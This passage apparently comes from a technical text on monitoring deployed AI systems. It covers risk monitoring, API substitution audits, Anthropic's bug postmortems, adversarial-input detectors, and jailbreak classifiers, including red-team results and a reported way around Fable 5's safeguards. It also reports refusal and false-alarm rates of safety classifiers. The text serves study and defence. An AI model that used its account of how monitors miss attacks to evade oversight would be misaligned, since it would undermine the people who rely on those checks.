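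Even a small number of true labels removes much of this dependence on untestable assumptions. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) argues that an alarm should respond to shifts that harm performance and ignore the rest, and that continuous checking should not drive up its false-alarm rate. The paper's method uses labels that arrive after the predictions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, extended it to use machine-made labels as well. At each step, they estimate the subject system's error rate as

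$$\hat{R} = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\ell(f(\tilde{x}_j),\tilde{y}_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),y_i) - \frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(f(x_i),\tilde{y}_i)$$

Here $f$ is the subject system and $\ell$ is its loss on a case, which in the simplest version is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. A labelling model supplies labels $\tilde{y}$ for all cases, and people supply the true labels $y$ for only $n$ of them. The other $N$ cases have only machine-made labels. The weight $\eta$ sets how much the estimate relies on the labelling model.

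Suppose $\eta$ is 1 and the labelling model marks 12% of 1,000 unchecked answers as wrong. People check another 100 answers and find 18 wrong, but the labelling model marks only 11 of them as wrong. It undercounts errors by about seven per hundred answers, so the combined estimate is $12 + 18 - 11 = 19\%$. On average, the labelling model's mistakes cancel out because they enter the first and last terms with opposite signs. The combined estimate also varies less than one from the 100 checked answers alone, as long as the labelling model usually agrees with people.

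A poor labelling model makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it. Zhang and colleagues use past data to adjust the weight $\eta$ according to how strongly the losses under the two kinds of label are correlated. If the labelling model is useless, the ideal $\eta$ is zero and the method uses only the true labels.

The alarm compares an upper bound on the error rate under normal conditions with a lower bound on the average error rate since monitoring began. It goes off when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower bound is constructed to hold at all times at once, so checking it every hour instead of once a month doesn't break the limit on the overall chance of a false alarm. With a daily test that has a 5% false-alarm rate each day, the chance of at least one false alarm would grow as monitoring continued.

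The guarantee holds regardless of the quality of the machine-made labels, but only if the checked cases are a fair sample of the system's current work. A team that labelled only the answers customers complained about would overestimate the error rate. The guarantee can also be loose. In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm.

In testing, the method received one true label and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the average error rate passed the limit at step 600. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 760, and the method using only true labels did so at about step 800. A method using no true labels never raised an alarm during the test.

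In another test, a language model began receiving harder questions at step 200, and its average error rate passed the limit at step 280. The combined method raised the alarm at about step 500, by which point the model had handled about 4,800 questions since the change. The method using only true labels raised it at about step 530, so the machine-made labels saved some time, but detection depended mostly on the true labels. Part of the delay comes from averaging over the whole monitoring period, which dilutes recent errors with earlier successes. The combined method's alarm came at step 509 on average with the weakest labelling model and at step 450 with the strongest.

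### Noticing that a served model has changed

A customer who uses a language model through an application programming interface (API) usually sees only the text it returns. The simplest way to notice a change in the model is to send the same test questions every day and compare the scores, but small changes are hard to detect this way. If a model normally gets 90% of 500 questions right and its answers vary independently from day to day, the score will fall by three points or more from one day to the next about 6% of the time by chance.

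Language models choose words partly at random, so comparing the answers word for word doesn't work. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses this randomness as evidence. When asked to pick a number, each model picks some numbers more often than others. An auditor can ask for a single token many times and compare how often each answer occurs with the known pattern for the advertised model. Each sample uses only one token of output.

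An auditor can run a trusted copy of a model for comparison if its weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public. *One Token Is Enough* cites an earlier audit by Gao and colleagues, in which a third of the services offering Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, deviated from the reference weights. A deviation does not prove dishonesty, because providers often round the weights to fewer bits to save memory. This rounding, called quantization, can change the answers slightly.

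*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) uses a trusted copy of a model to detect substitutions, including a version of Google's Gemma model rounded to four bits. For each prompt, the test scores the API's response and a set of responses from the trusted copy, then ranks the API's response among them. If both come from the same model, every rank is equally likely over many prompts. Clustering at certain ranks suggests a different model. The auditor must know the intended settings, but honest providers often don't publish theirs. They may vary the randomness of word choice, penalise repetition or add hidden instructions to each request.

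*API-TAIL* (2026) tries to allow for those differences. The auditor runs the advertised model on each returned response and measures how surprising each token is. The surprisal of a token with probability $q$ is $-\log q$. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1. Their surprisals are 0.11 and 2.30, and the expected surprisal is $0.9 \times 0.11 + 0.1 \times 2.30$, or about 0.33. If the rarer token appears, the excess surprisal is about 1.98. If the common one appears, it is about −0.22. The method adds up the excesses over a response and divides by their expected spread:

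$$z(T) = \frac{\sum_t \left(s_t(T) - H_t(T)\right)}{\sqrt{\sum_t \sigma_t^2(T)}}$$

In this formula, $s_t$ is the surprisal of token $t$, $H_t$ is its expected value and $\sigma_t^2$ is its variance. All three depend on the temperature $T$, which controls how random the word choice is, as it does in calibration. The auditor picks the temperature that centres the whole batch's scores on zero. This removes most of the effect of a provider's settings, because they shift every response in a similar way. Responses from a substitute model tend to stand out individually, so the auditor counts the responses with a score above 3.

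To decide what count is too high, the auditor generates responses from the trusted copy under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations. For each configuration, the auditor finds the count that 95% of simulated honest audits do not exceed. The auditor uses the highest of these counts as the threshold, so an honest provider with unusual settings should pass. The model developer's own service passed only when the configurations included repetition penalties.

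With 200 requests per audit, the false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 ordinary services. The researchers also created audits in which a substitute answered 10% of the requests. *API-TAIL* detected at least 69% of these audits in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and request settings. In the researchers' controlled comparison of methods, the rank-based test detected none when it had to tolerate the same range of configurations. An audit cost less than $0.16 in API charges and took a few minutes of computing on the auditor's side.

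In all three weak results, the substitute was the previous release of the advertised model, at the same size. When the old release came from one provider and requests used ordinary user settings, the method detected the substitution in 69% of audits. When it came from the developer's own platform, the method detected none, even with 400 requests. At a substitution rate of 25%, it detected 7%. A provider that quietly kept an old version in service could therefore go unnoticed. The method also needs the advertised model's weights, so customers cannot use it to audit closed models such as Claude.

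### Faults that users noticed first

Developers of closed models have full access to their systems but can still miss a decline in quality. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes how three bugs degraded Claude's responses in August and September 2025. The first began on 5 August and initially sent 0.8% of requests for the model Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. A routine change on 29 August to how the company spread traffic between servers made this worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had consistently poor results while others saw nothing wrong.

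On 25 August, a faulty configuration on one type of chip began to give high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some users who asked questions in English got answers containing Thai or Chinese characters, and some got code with obvious syntax errors. Another change deployed that day exposed a bug in the compiler, the software that translates the model's calculations into instructions for the chip. To save time, the system used an approximate method to find the most probable next tokens, and the bug sometimes made that method return completely wrong results. Whether the bug appeared depended on details such as which operations had run just before and whether debugging tools were on. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but engineers removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying problem.

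Anthropic ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements and released changes to small groups first, but none of this caught the degradation. The company wrote that it "relied too heavily on noisy evaluations" and that Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a corrupted token might not change a test score. The small share of affected requests also made detection harder. If a model scores 90% and a bug ruins the answers to 0.8% of requests, its score falls by about 0.7 points. Two independent runs would need about 14,000 questions each for that drop to be twice the usual random variation.

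User reports revealed the problem slowly. In early August they looked like ordinary complaints, and Anthropic opened an investigation late in the month only because they persisted. Privacy controls then limited which conversations engineers could examine. The company's public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), lists the incident as resolved on 17 September, six weeks after the first bug appeared. Anthropic said it had developed more sensitive evaluations and would run quality evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users. It also added a test for unexpected characters and replaced the approximate search for likely tokens with an exact one.

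A similar episode followed in spring 2026, although the model itself was sound. In April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced a month of complaints to three changes in the software around the model. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make responses faster. On 26 March, it introduced a feature meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour, but a bug cleared it again on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. On 16 April, it added an instruction to keep final responses to 100 words unless the task needed more.

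The reasoning bug got through human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The word limit passed weeks of internal testing. After users complained, the company ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop from the word limit. Without user feedback, Anthropic might not have known it needed the broader evaluations.

Outside users often learn of such problems only from a status page. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) that it was investigating a problem affecting three API services. The initial notice did not give a cause or specify whether the answers had become worse or only slower.

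Anthropic also tested whether an AI code reviewer could have caught the reasoning bug. Given all the relevant code, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug in the original change, while the older Opus 4.6 did not.

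## Detecting inputs made to deceive the model

An adversarial input is one that somebody has deliberately made to cause a wrong or forbidden output. It differs from accidents such as rain on a lens, a broken data feed or a faulty chip because an attacker may also look for a way past the assessor.

A small, calculated change to a photograph can make an image-recognition model mislabel it when the model had labeled the original correctly, even though the photograph looks the same to a person. Researchers describe the size of the change as a distance, such as the largest change to any single pixel value. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, and a common limit in experiments is 8, about 3% of the range.

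Attackers target language models with text. A jailbreak is an input meant to bypass a model's safeguards, usually to obtain an answer that the developer has forbidden. A prompt injection is a hostile instruction hidden in material that the model processes for a user, such as a web page or an email, so the user may be the victim.

Ordinary data checks miss most inputs made to deceive the model. If no pixel value changes by more than 8, the average brightness can't change by more than about 3% of the range, so a brightness test will usually pass the image. A batch test such as the population stability index won't detect one altered image among thousands. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can usually recognise data from outside the operational design domain, but have much more trouble finding inputs that resemble the training data and trigger a flaw in the model.

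A hostile request can also be worded like an ordinary one. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a medicine for high blood pressure. The drug's developers began by isolating the compounds in snake venom that make blood pressure crash. A pharmacologist and a poisoner could ask about those compounds in the same words.

### What the detectors measure

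Researchers have therefore built detectors specifically for adversarial inputs. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) examines 14 detectors, all for images, including examples of the main approaches.

One approach is to measure how far an input lies from the training data in the model's internal features, the values that its neurons compute. The boxes in the previous section do this crudely. A detector by Lee and colleagues uses the Mahalanobis distance, which takes account of how much each value normally varies:

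$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the list of feature values for the new input, $\mu$ is the average of these lists for a class, and $\Sigma$ describes how much the values vary and how they vary together. Suppose two unrelated neurons average 0.40 and 0.48 for a class, with spreads of 0.05 and 0.02. An input with values of 0.50 and 0.54 is two spreads away on one neuron and three on the other, so its distance is $\sqrt{2^2 + 3^2}$, or about 3.6. Other detectors measure the distance to the nearest training examples instead of the class average.

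Detectors by Xu and colleagues and by Roth and colleagues alter the input slightly and measure how much the output changes. If a sign reader labels an image "30" with a confidence of 0.95, it should give nearly the same answer after the assessor blurs the image a little. If the confidence drops to 0.40, the label depended on fine detail that the reader would probably not need to recognize a real sign. A weakness of this method is that genuine signs can also produce unstable answers when they are small or distant.

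Engineers can also train a classifier to recognise known attacks. They can use a separate model or, as Grosse and colleagues did, give the model itself an extra output class for adversarial inputs. The classifier learns what an attack looks like from examples, so engineers don't have to define it in advance, but it may not recognise an attack unlike those examples.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr proved that, if computing time is ignored, a detector that works against changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier that withstands changes half as large. Detection seems easier than that because an assessor only has to reject a suspicious image, while a robust classifier has to work out what the image showed before the attacker changed it.

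The proof depends on two definitions. A classifier is robust on an image $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it gives the correct label to every image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A detector here is a classifier that can also reject an image. It is robust on $x$ at distance $\epsilon$ if it labels $x$ itself correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered image within $\epsilon$ of $x$. A detector that rejects everything is not robust, because it must label the unaltered image.

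Suppose someone has a detector that is robust at distance 8. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier that is robust at distance 4. Given an image $\hat{x}$ that an attacker may have altered, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on $\hat{x}$. If the detector gives a label, output that label.
2. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, search all the images within distance 4 of it for one that the detector accepts, and output the detector's label for that image.
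3. If there is no such image, guess.

Let $x$ be the original image, and suppose that the attacker moved it by at most 4. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, its label is correct, because $\hat{x}$ is well within 8 of the original. If it rejects $\hat{x}$, the search is bound to find something, because the original is within 4 of $\hat{x}$ and the detector accepts the original. The search may come across a different image, $x'$, first. But $x'$ can't be far from the original either:

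$$d(x, x') \le d(x, \hat{x}) + d(\hat{x}, x') \le 4 + 4 = 8$$

The detector is robust up to 8 and has accepted $x'$, so its label for $x'$ is correct. So the classifier never has to guess on such an image. The same argument works for any distance $\epsilon$ and its half, on every image where the detector is robust. A detector robust on 90% of images at distance 8 yields a classifier robust on at least 90% at distance 4.

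Nobody could run this classifier, because it would have too many images to search. A 32-by-32-pixel colour photograph has 3,072 values, and each could change by any whole number from −4 to 4, which gives up to $9^{3072}$ images, a number with more than 2,900 digits. The construction does not need more training data, though, because it uses the finished detector as it is.

Tramèr also proved the converse. One can turn a classifier that is robust at distance 4 into a detector for distance 8 by rejecting any image that has a differently labelled image within 4 of it. If an attacker has altered a photograph by a distance of 8, the image halfway between the original and the altered version is within 4 of both. The classifier labels that halfway image correctly, so if it mislabels the altered image, the two labels differ and the detector rejects the altered image. This detector is also impractically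 slow, and it rejects some unaltered images. The same factor of two appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

### What the result implies for published detectors

The reduction lets researchers check claims of strong detection. A claim of 90% at distance 8 implies a classifier with 90% at distance 4, and researchers have measured robust classifiers much more thoroughly than detectors. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the best robust classifier without extra data reached about 79% at distance 4 when Tramèr wrote. So either the detector implied an unreported breakthrough in robust classification, or its claimed figure was too high.

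For 12 of the 14 detectors, the published results implied a classifier well beyond the best then known. One by Miller and colleagues implied 75% accuracy where the best classifier managed 30%. The detectors described above fared as follows, on different datasets and at different distances:

| Detector | What it measures | Accuracy implied by its results | Best known classifier at half the distance |
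|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | Distance in internal features | At least 81% | 59% |
| Xu and colleagues | Change in output | At least 67% | 54% |
| Roth and colleagues | Change in output | At least 66% | 79% |
| Grosse and colleagues | Resemblance to known attacks | At least 98% | 94% |

Many papers don't report robust accuracy directly, so Tramèr estimated a minimum by subtracting the possible errors from 100%. A detector by Raghuram and colleagues missed up to 19% of attacks on CIFAR-10 and rejected up to 20% of ordinary images, and the underlying classifier was wrong on 5%. In the worst case, where these failures never overlap, accuracy would be at least $100 - 19 - 20 - 5 = 56\%$. The best classifier at half the distance reached 10%. On a dataset of handwritten digits, the same detector's results covered changes larger than the average distance between an image of one digit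 and the nearest image of a different digit, a range over which no detector could be reliable.

A detector scores lower against attackers who know how it works, so its scores on a fixed set of attacks overstate the protection it gives. Tramèr considers this the main reason for the implausible results. Other researchers had already broken many of the 14 detectors with stronger tests.

The argument does not prove any particular claim false. A classifier with unlimited computing time might be far more robust than today's, which would make a strong detector less surprising. Tramèr thinks this is unlikely because robustness seems to be limited by a lack of data, not computing time. His evidence, which he does not present as proof, is that researchers can already train a classifier to resist every tested attack on its CIFAR-10 training images, but much of that resistance disappears on new images.

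In practice, being able to reject inputs also roughly doubled the size of change that a system could withstand, as the theory predicts. Among methods with a mathematical guarantee of robustness, the best classifier had a guaranteed accuracy of 39% at distance 4, while a detector had 37% at distance 8. Unlike Tramèr's construction, this detector runs at a practical speed, but its accuracy was still poor.

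The theorem does not cover some attacks. An attacker who covers part of an image with a patch can change those pixels completely, and the usual measure of a patch's size does not satisfy the distance rule in the proof. The theorem also has little bearing on jailbreaks, because a forbidden request need not be a slightly altered version of a harmless one, and an assessor that recognises it has no original label to recover. For language models, the evidence has to come from testing the detectors themselves.

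### Classifiers that guard language models

The best-documented detectors in use are Anthropic's. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) introduced separate models that check the inputs and outputs of Claude models and block dangerous content, mainly about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Developers write a "constitution", a list of rules about what is and isn't allowed. The rules allow school chemistry homework, for example. Another model generates example conversations from the rules, and the classifiers are trained on those conversations.

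According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, this first generation reduced the success rate of a set of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. In the terms used earlier, the safety gain was about 0.82, the residual hazard was 0.044 and coverage was 95%. The classifiers also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computing.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that uses less compute. The first generation checked questions and answers separately, and testers found ways to exploit this. The new classifier evaluates each answer together with the conversation that led to it. Using one large classifier to do this for every exchange took 50% more compute than the old system, so the team divided the work into two stages.

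A linear probe, one of the activation-based methods discussed in the previous section, checks every conversation. It needs very little extra computation because it takes a weighted sum of values that the guarded model has already produced for each token. For an open-weight model of 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe uses about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for running a separate small model.

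The probe has to judge an answer while the model is still writing it, but its training examples have only one label for the whole conversation. Many harmful conversations begin harmlessly. If two of them share an opening and only one turns harmful, ordinary training pushes the probe to rate the opening as 50% likely to be harmful. The team therefore weighted each token's share of the training penalty by the probe's own score:

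$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar{z}_t/\tau)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(\bar{z}_{t'}/\tau)}$$

Here $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how strongly the weight favours high scores. With $\tau = 1$, a token with a score of 2 counts about 150 times as much as one with a score of −3. The probe is therefore barely penalised for giving a low score to the harmless opening of a harmful conversation, but heavily penalised for a confident alarm in a harmless one. Averaging over 16 tokens keeps a single odd word from setting off the alarm.

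If the probe's score passes a threshold, a larger classifier reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores:

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

A probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 give −0.25, so a strongly negative classifier score can largely cancel a positive probe score. Frequent false alarms from the probe are acceptable because each one leads only to a second reading. OpenAI also uses two stages. Cunningham and colleagues explain that its first stage, which takes little compute, identifies the topic, such as biology, whereas Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak.

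On about 7,000 recorded conversations from earlier attacks, the best probe alone missed about 1.4% of attacks, nearly matching the larger classifier. Combining the two worked better than either, but the team chose the best mix of scores on this same fixed set of attacks, which makes the combined result look somewhat better than it should. The probe also flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did.

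In a more demanding test, the team paid people to break each system. It gave them eight forbidden questions and counted a high-risk vulnerability whenever one technique got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Computing cost (first type = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
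| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is clearly large. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computing needed to run Claude Opus 4. The improvement in robustness is less certain, because the counts are small and the team changed the questions and rewards between some rounds. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would find 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, and if the attempts were independent, they would find one or none about 12% of the time by chance. In about 1,700 hours of trying, no tester found a universal jailbreak for the final system, meaning one technique that got substantial answers to all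 eight questions. Experts outside the reward programme did find universal jailbreaks for the system with a small and a large classifier, but they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

The final system's refusal rate was 0.05%, about a third lower than the older design's 0.073% in the team's own comparison. Anthropic reports an 87% drop because it compares the 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the first generation in 2025. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month of live requests to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025, in a shadow deployment, where a system scores requests but doesn't act on the results. Out of a million requests, the probe would have sent about 55,000 for a second reading, and the system would have refused about 500. Anthropic's announcement presents the 0.05% as a rate for harmless requests, but the paper counts all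 requests. Most requests were probably harmless anyway, since genuine attempts to build weapons are rare.

Even a successful jailbreak may give the attacker a worse model. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but its accuracy fell to 49% with one known jailbreak technique and 32% with another. Cunningham and colleagues worry about the gap between the two techniques because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce accuracy less.

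### Claude Fable 5 and its fallback

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its most capable public model, in June 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that separate classifiers screen every request for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry content, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training another model on its answers. At launch, Claude Opus 4.8, a weaker model, answered flagged requests so that users would not simply get a refusal, and users saw a notice when this happened. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, for approved organisations.

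The softer response let Anthropic set the classifiers to raise far more alarms. The company deliberately has them flag many requests that are probably harmless, and calls this band of requests a safety margin. The fallback occurred in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05% above, because a session can contain many requests. At 0.05% per request, about 1% of 20-request sessions would set off an alarm. Anthropic's launch announcement doesn't include how much computing the new classifiers use.

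Before the launch, outside testers spent over 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak and found none, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. Another tester sent Fable 5 single harmful requests about cyberattacks, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks, and it complied with none. Three days after the release, the US government imposed export controls because Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards, and Anthropic suspended both models.

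Anthropic argues in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the technique reached only the safety margin, because it had exposed routine defensive work and several weaker models could find the same software flaws. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks this one known technique in over 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The company also wrote that probably no model can be made fully resistant to jailbreaks.

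Telling users about an alarm can also lead to more false alarms. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's apology for safeguards that had acted invisibly. The company said visible safeguards are easier to work around, so keeping them robust would mean more false alarms until the classifiers improved.

Fable 5 launched with nearly all biology questions blocked. In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to include detailed exceptions for harmless uses, generated new training data and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%, and the remaining ones went to the newer Opus 5. Questions about lab results and symptoms now usually reach Fable, while those about virology, toxicology and molecular design do not. Anthropic said the new classifier still generally caught harmful requests, but it did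 not publish a miss rate, which makes any loss of protection much harder to judge than the gain in availability.

*Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the next version, Fable 5.1, also had about 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session in Anthropic's programming tool. Part of the drop came from a policy change, since Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities, but not to write code that exploits them. Anthropic says Fable 5.1's safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

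Benchmark scores give some idea of how much the alarms hinder legitimate users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, the model scored 60.9% as Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% as Fable 5.1, where Opus 4.8 handled the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards flagged. Rerouting also makes the model harder for outsiders to assess. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus. Anthropic kept the arrangement in its latest release, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Everyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organisations working in those fields can apply for Mythos.

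## Predicting or judging failures case by case

The checks described so far each look for a particular cause of failure, such as unfamiliar data, a faulty model or an attack. Engineers can also train a second model, called a learned assessor, on a record of which cases the subject system got right and wrong. The assessor estimates how likely the subject system is to succeed on a new case, without looking for a particular cause of failure. Engineers can also have a language model read each output and rate its risk.

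### Training an assessor

The record has to come from data that the subject system did not learn from, because a model usually makes far fewer errors on its own training data than on new cases. Engineers run the system on labelled test cases and write one row per case, with a description of the instance $i$, a description of the system $s$ and the result $v$. For two imaginary sign readers, three rows might look like this:

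| Instance $i$ | System $s$ | Result $v$ |
|---|---|---|
| 30 sign, clear day, 15 metres away | Reader A | 1 (right) |
| 80 sign, heavy rain, 60 metres away | Reader A | 0 (wrong) |
| 80 sign, heavy rain, 60 metres away | Reader B | 1 (right) |

An ordinary learning method uses thousands of such rows to estimate $p(v \mid s, i)$, the probability of result $v$ when system $s$ receives instance $i$. The last two rows describe the same sign, which helps the assessor distinguish a difficult sign from a system that reads signs poorly. Engineers must keep all rows for one sign together, in either the training data or the test data. Otherwise, the assessor could score well by memorising which signs are hard.

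Suppose the assessor gives Reader A a 55% chance of reading the next rainy sign correctly and Reader B a 90% chance. The car can avoid using Reader A on this sign, send the image to Reader B, or warn the driver. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for assessors, lists the same three uses. It doesn't let assessors see the subject system's output, so a persuasive wrong answer can't mislead them.

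An outside auditor can do all of this without the subject system's weights or code, by sending test cases through an API and marking the answers. The auditor can also choose what $v$ measures. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues point out that a language model may have well-calibrated next-word probabilities and still provide no estimate of how toxic its text will be. An auditor who scores the toxicity of past outputs can train an assessor to predict the toxicity of new ones. The auditor has to pay for the test runs and the marking, and the results go out of date when the developer changes the system.

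*Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components* (Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues, 2024) is an early example for road signs. Their speed-sign reader was right on 98% of clean images. They applied every combination of five levels of haze and five of blur to 4,110 images, producing 25 versions of the dataset and 102,750 images in total, and measured the sign reader's accuracy on each version. Accuracy was above 70% on 15 versions, and under those conditions the car could drive normally. It had to limit its speed for the seven versions between 40% and 70%, and stop or hand over to a person for the three below 40%.

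A second network learned to predict the group from a single image and was right on 92% of test images, compared with the 60% it would have scored by always answering "drive normally". The test was also easy because the researchers split the images at random, so the training and test data contained differently blurred copies of the same photographs. More importantly, every image in a version got the same label, whether or not the reader had misread that image. The second network therefore learned to recognise bad conditions but could not pick out the occasional clearly visible sign that the reader gets wrong.

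### Choosing what to predict

Sometimes the result to be predicted is a number, such as the error in a forecast of a household's energy use. An operator who cares about the squared error can train the assessor on squared errors, or train it on a different measure and convert its predictions afterwards. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues compared these two approaches on ten regression datasets, with results from 255 configurations of tree-based models on each.

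The best alternative was the logistic error:

$$L = \frac{2}{1 + 3^{-|e|/m}} - 1$$

Here $e$ is the error on one case and $m$ is the average size of the errors. An average error gives $L = 0.5$, and an error ten times as large gives almost 1, about twice as much. Squaring the error would make the larger one count 100 times as much, so a few outliers would dominate training.

The researchers gave each alternative one point for every dataset where it ranked cases significantly better than direct training, and subtracted one where it ranked them worse. Training on the logistic error scored 8 out of a possible 10 for predicting squared error and 3 for predicting absolute error. Training on squared errors that kept their plus or minus sign lost nine times and tied once. In ten classification datasets, training on a logarithmic score tended to work better than training directly on the two other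 scores they tried.

This is probably because the largest errors are often due to chance, which no assessor can learn to predict. However, the improvements were often small, and all the subject systems were tree-based models working on tables. The choice doesn't arise when the result is either right or wrong, as in most research on language models.

### Accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar tasks

In PredictaBoard, Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors, which predict whether the model will answer a question correctly. Each assessor converts the question's wording into a list of numbers and feeds it to a standard classifier. On MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult exam questions, the assessor did about as well as guessing in most of the 492 pairs. The best ranked successes above failures with an AUC near 0.7. People may not be much better at this.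 PredictaBoard cites a forecasting game by Carlini in which players only marginally beat chance at predicting when GPT-4 would succeed.

A more useful measure for an operator is the share of questions that the assessor can accept while keeping the error rate under a limit. With a limit of 20%, the best pairs accepted a good share, but this took little skill because the best language model was already right on 75% of all questions. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and was close to zero for every assessor at limits below 5%. Results were worse on a second benchmark that the assessors had not trained on, and the best pairs on the first benchmark were not the best on the second.

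*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* got better results by describing what a question demands. A language model scored each of 16,108 questions against 18 rubrics, for demands such as logical reasoning or specialist knowledge. A nineteenth number recorded how hard it is to guess the answer. For each of 15 subject models, the researchers trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees, on these 19 numbers. They compared it with a forest that used the question's wording and with a fine-tuned language model of 8 billion parameters. The table shows the average AUC, with more weight on the more accurate subject models:

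| Assessor's input | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 demand scores | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| Wording, as a list of numbers | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |
| Question text, read by a fine-tuned model | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |

On familiar tasks, the fine-tuned model did as well as the demand scores. It needed 300 hours of computing per subject on one graphics processor, while the demand scores, once they existed, needed four seconds on a laptop chip. The demand scores did better when the researchers held back whole benchmarks. Their expected calibration error rose only from 0.011 to 0.037, while the fine-tuned model's rose from 0.043 to 0.121. The assessor that used wording did slightly worse than guessing on these benchmarks.

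Even the demand scores lost accuracy. Their AUC for o1, an OpenAI reasoning model and the most accurate model in the study, fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers blame gaps in the range of questions and a shortage of very hard ones.

Work from 2026 extends these methods to agents, systems that carry out a task in many steps. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, studied agents that fix software. They used item response theory, a method from exam design, and gave separate ability scores to the language model, $\theta_m$, and to the scaffold, $\theta_s$, which is the software that supplies the model with tools and instructions. With $\beta_j$ for the difficulty of task $j$, the chance of success is

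$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_m + \theta_s - \beta_j)}}$$

A model with ability 1.0 in a scaffold with ability 0.5 has a 38% chance of succeeding at a task of difficulty 2.0. The researchers predicted the difficulty of a task that no agent had tried from a language model's ratings of the task on 15 criteria and a numerical summary of the task's text.

On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, the AUC for new tasks was 0.84, compared with 0.72 from predicting each agent's average success rate every time. The 0.84 depends on information from the reference solution and its tests, but a programmer with a new bug has no reference solution. With the problem description alone, the AUC was 0.79. On two benchmarks the predictor had not trained on, the best results were 0.70 and 0.74, close to those of the general-scales study.

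### Hard tasks and bad runs

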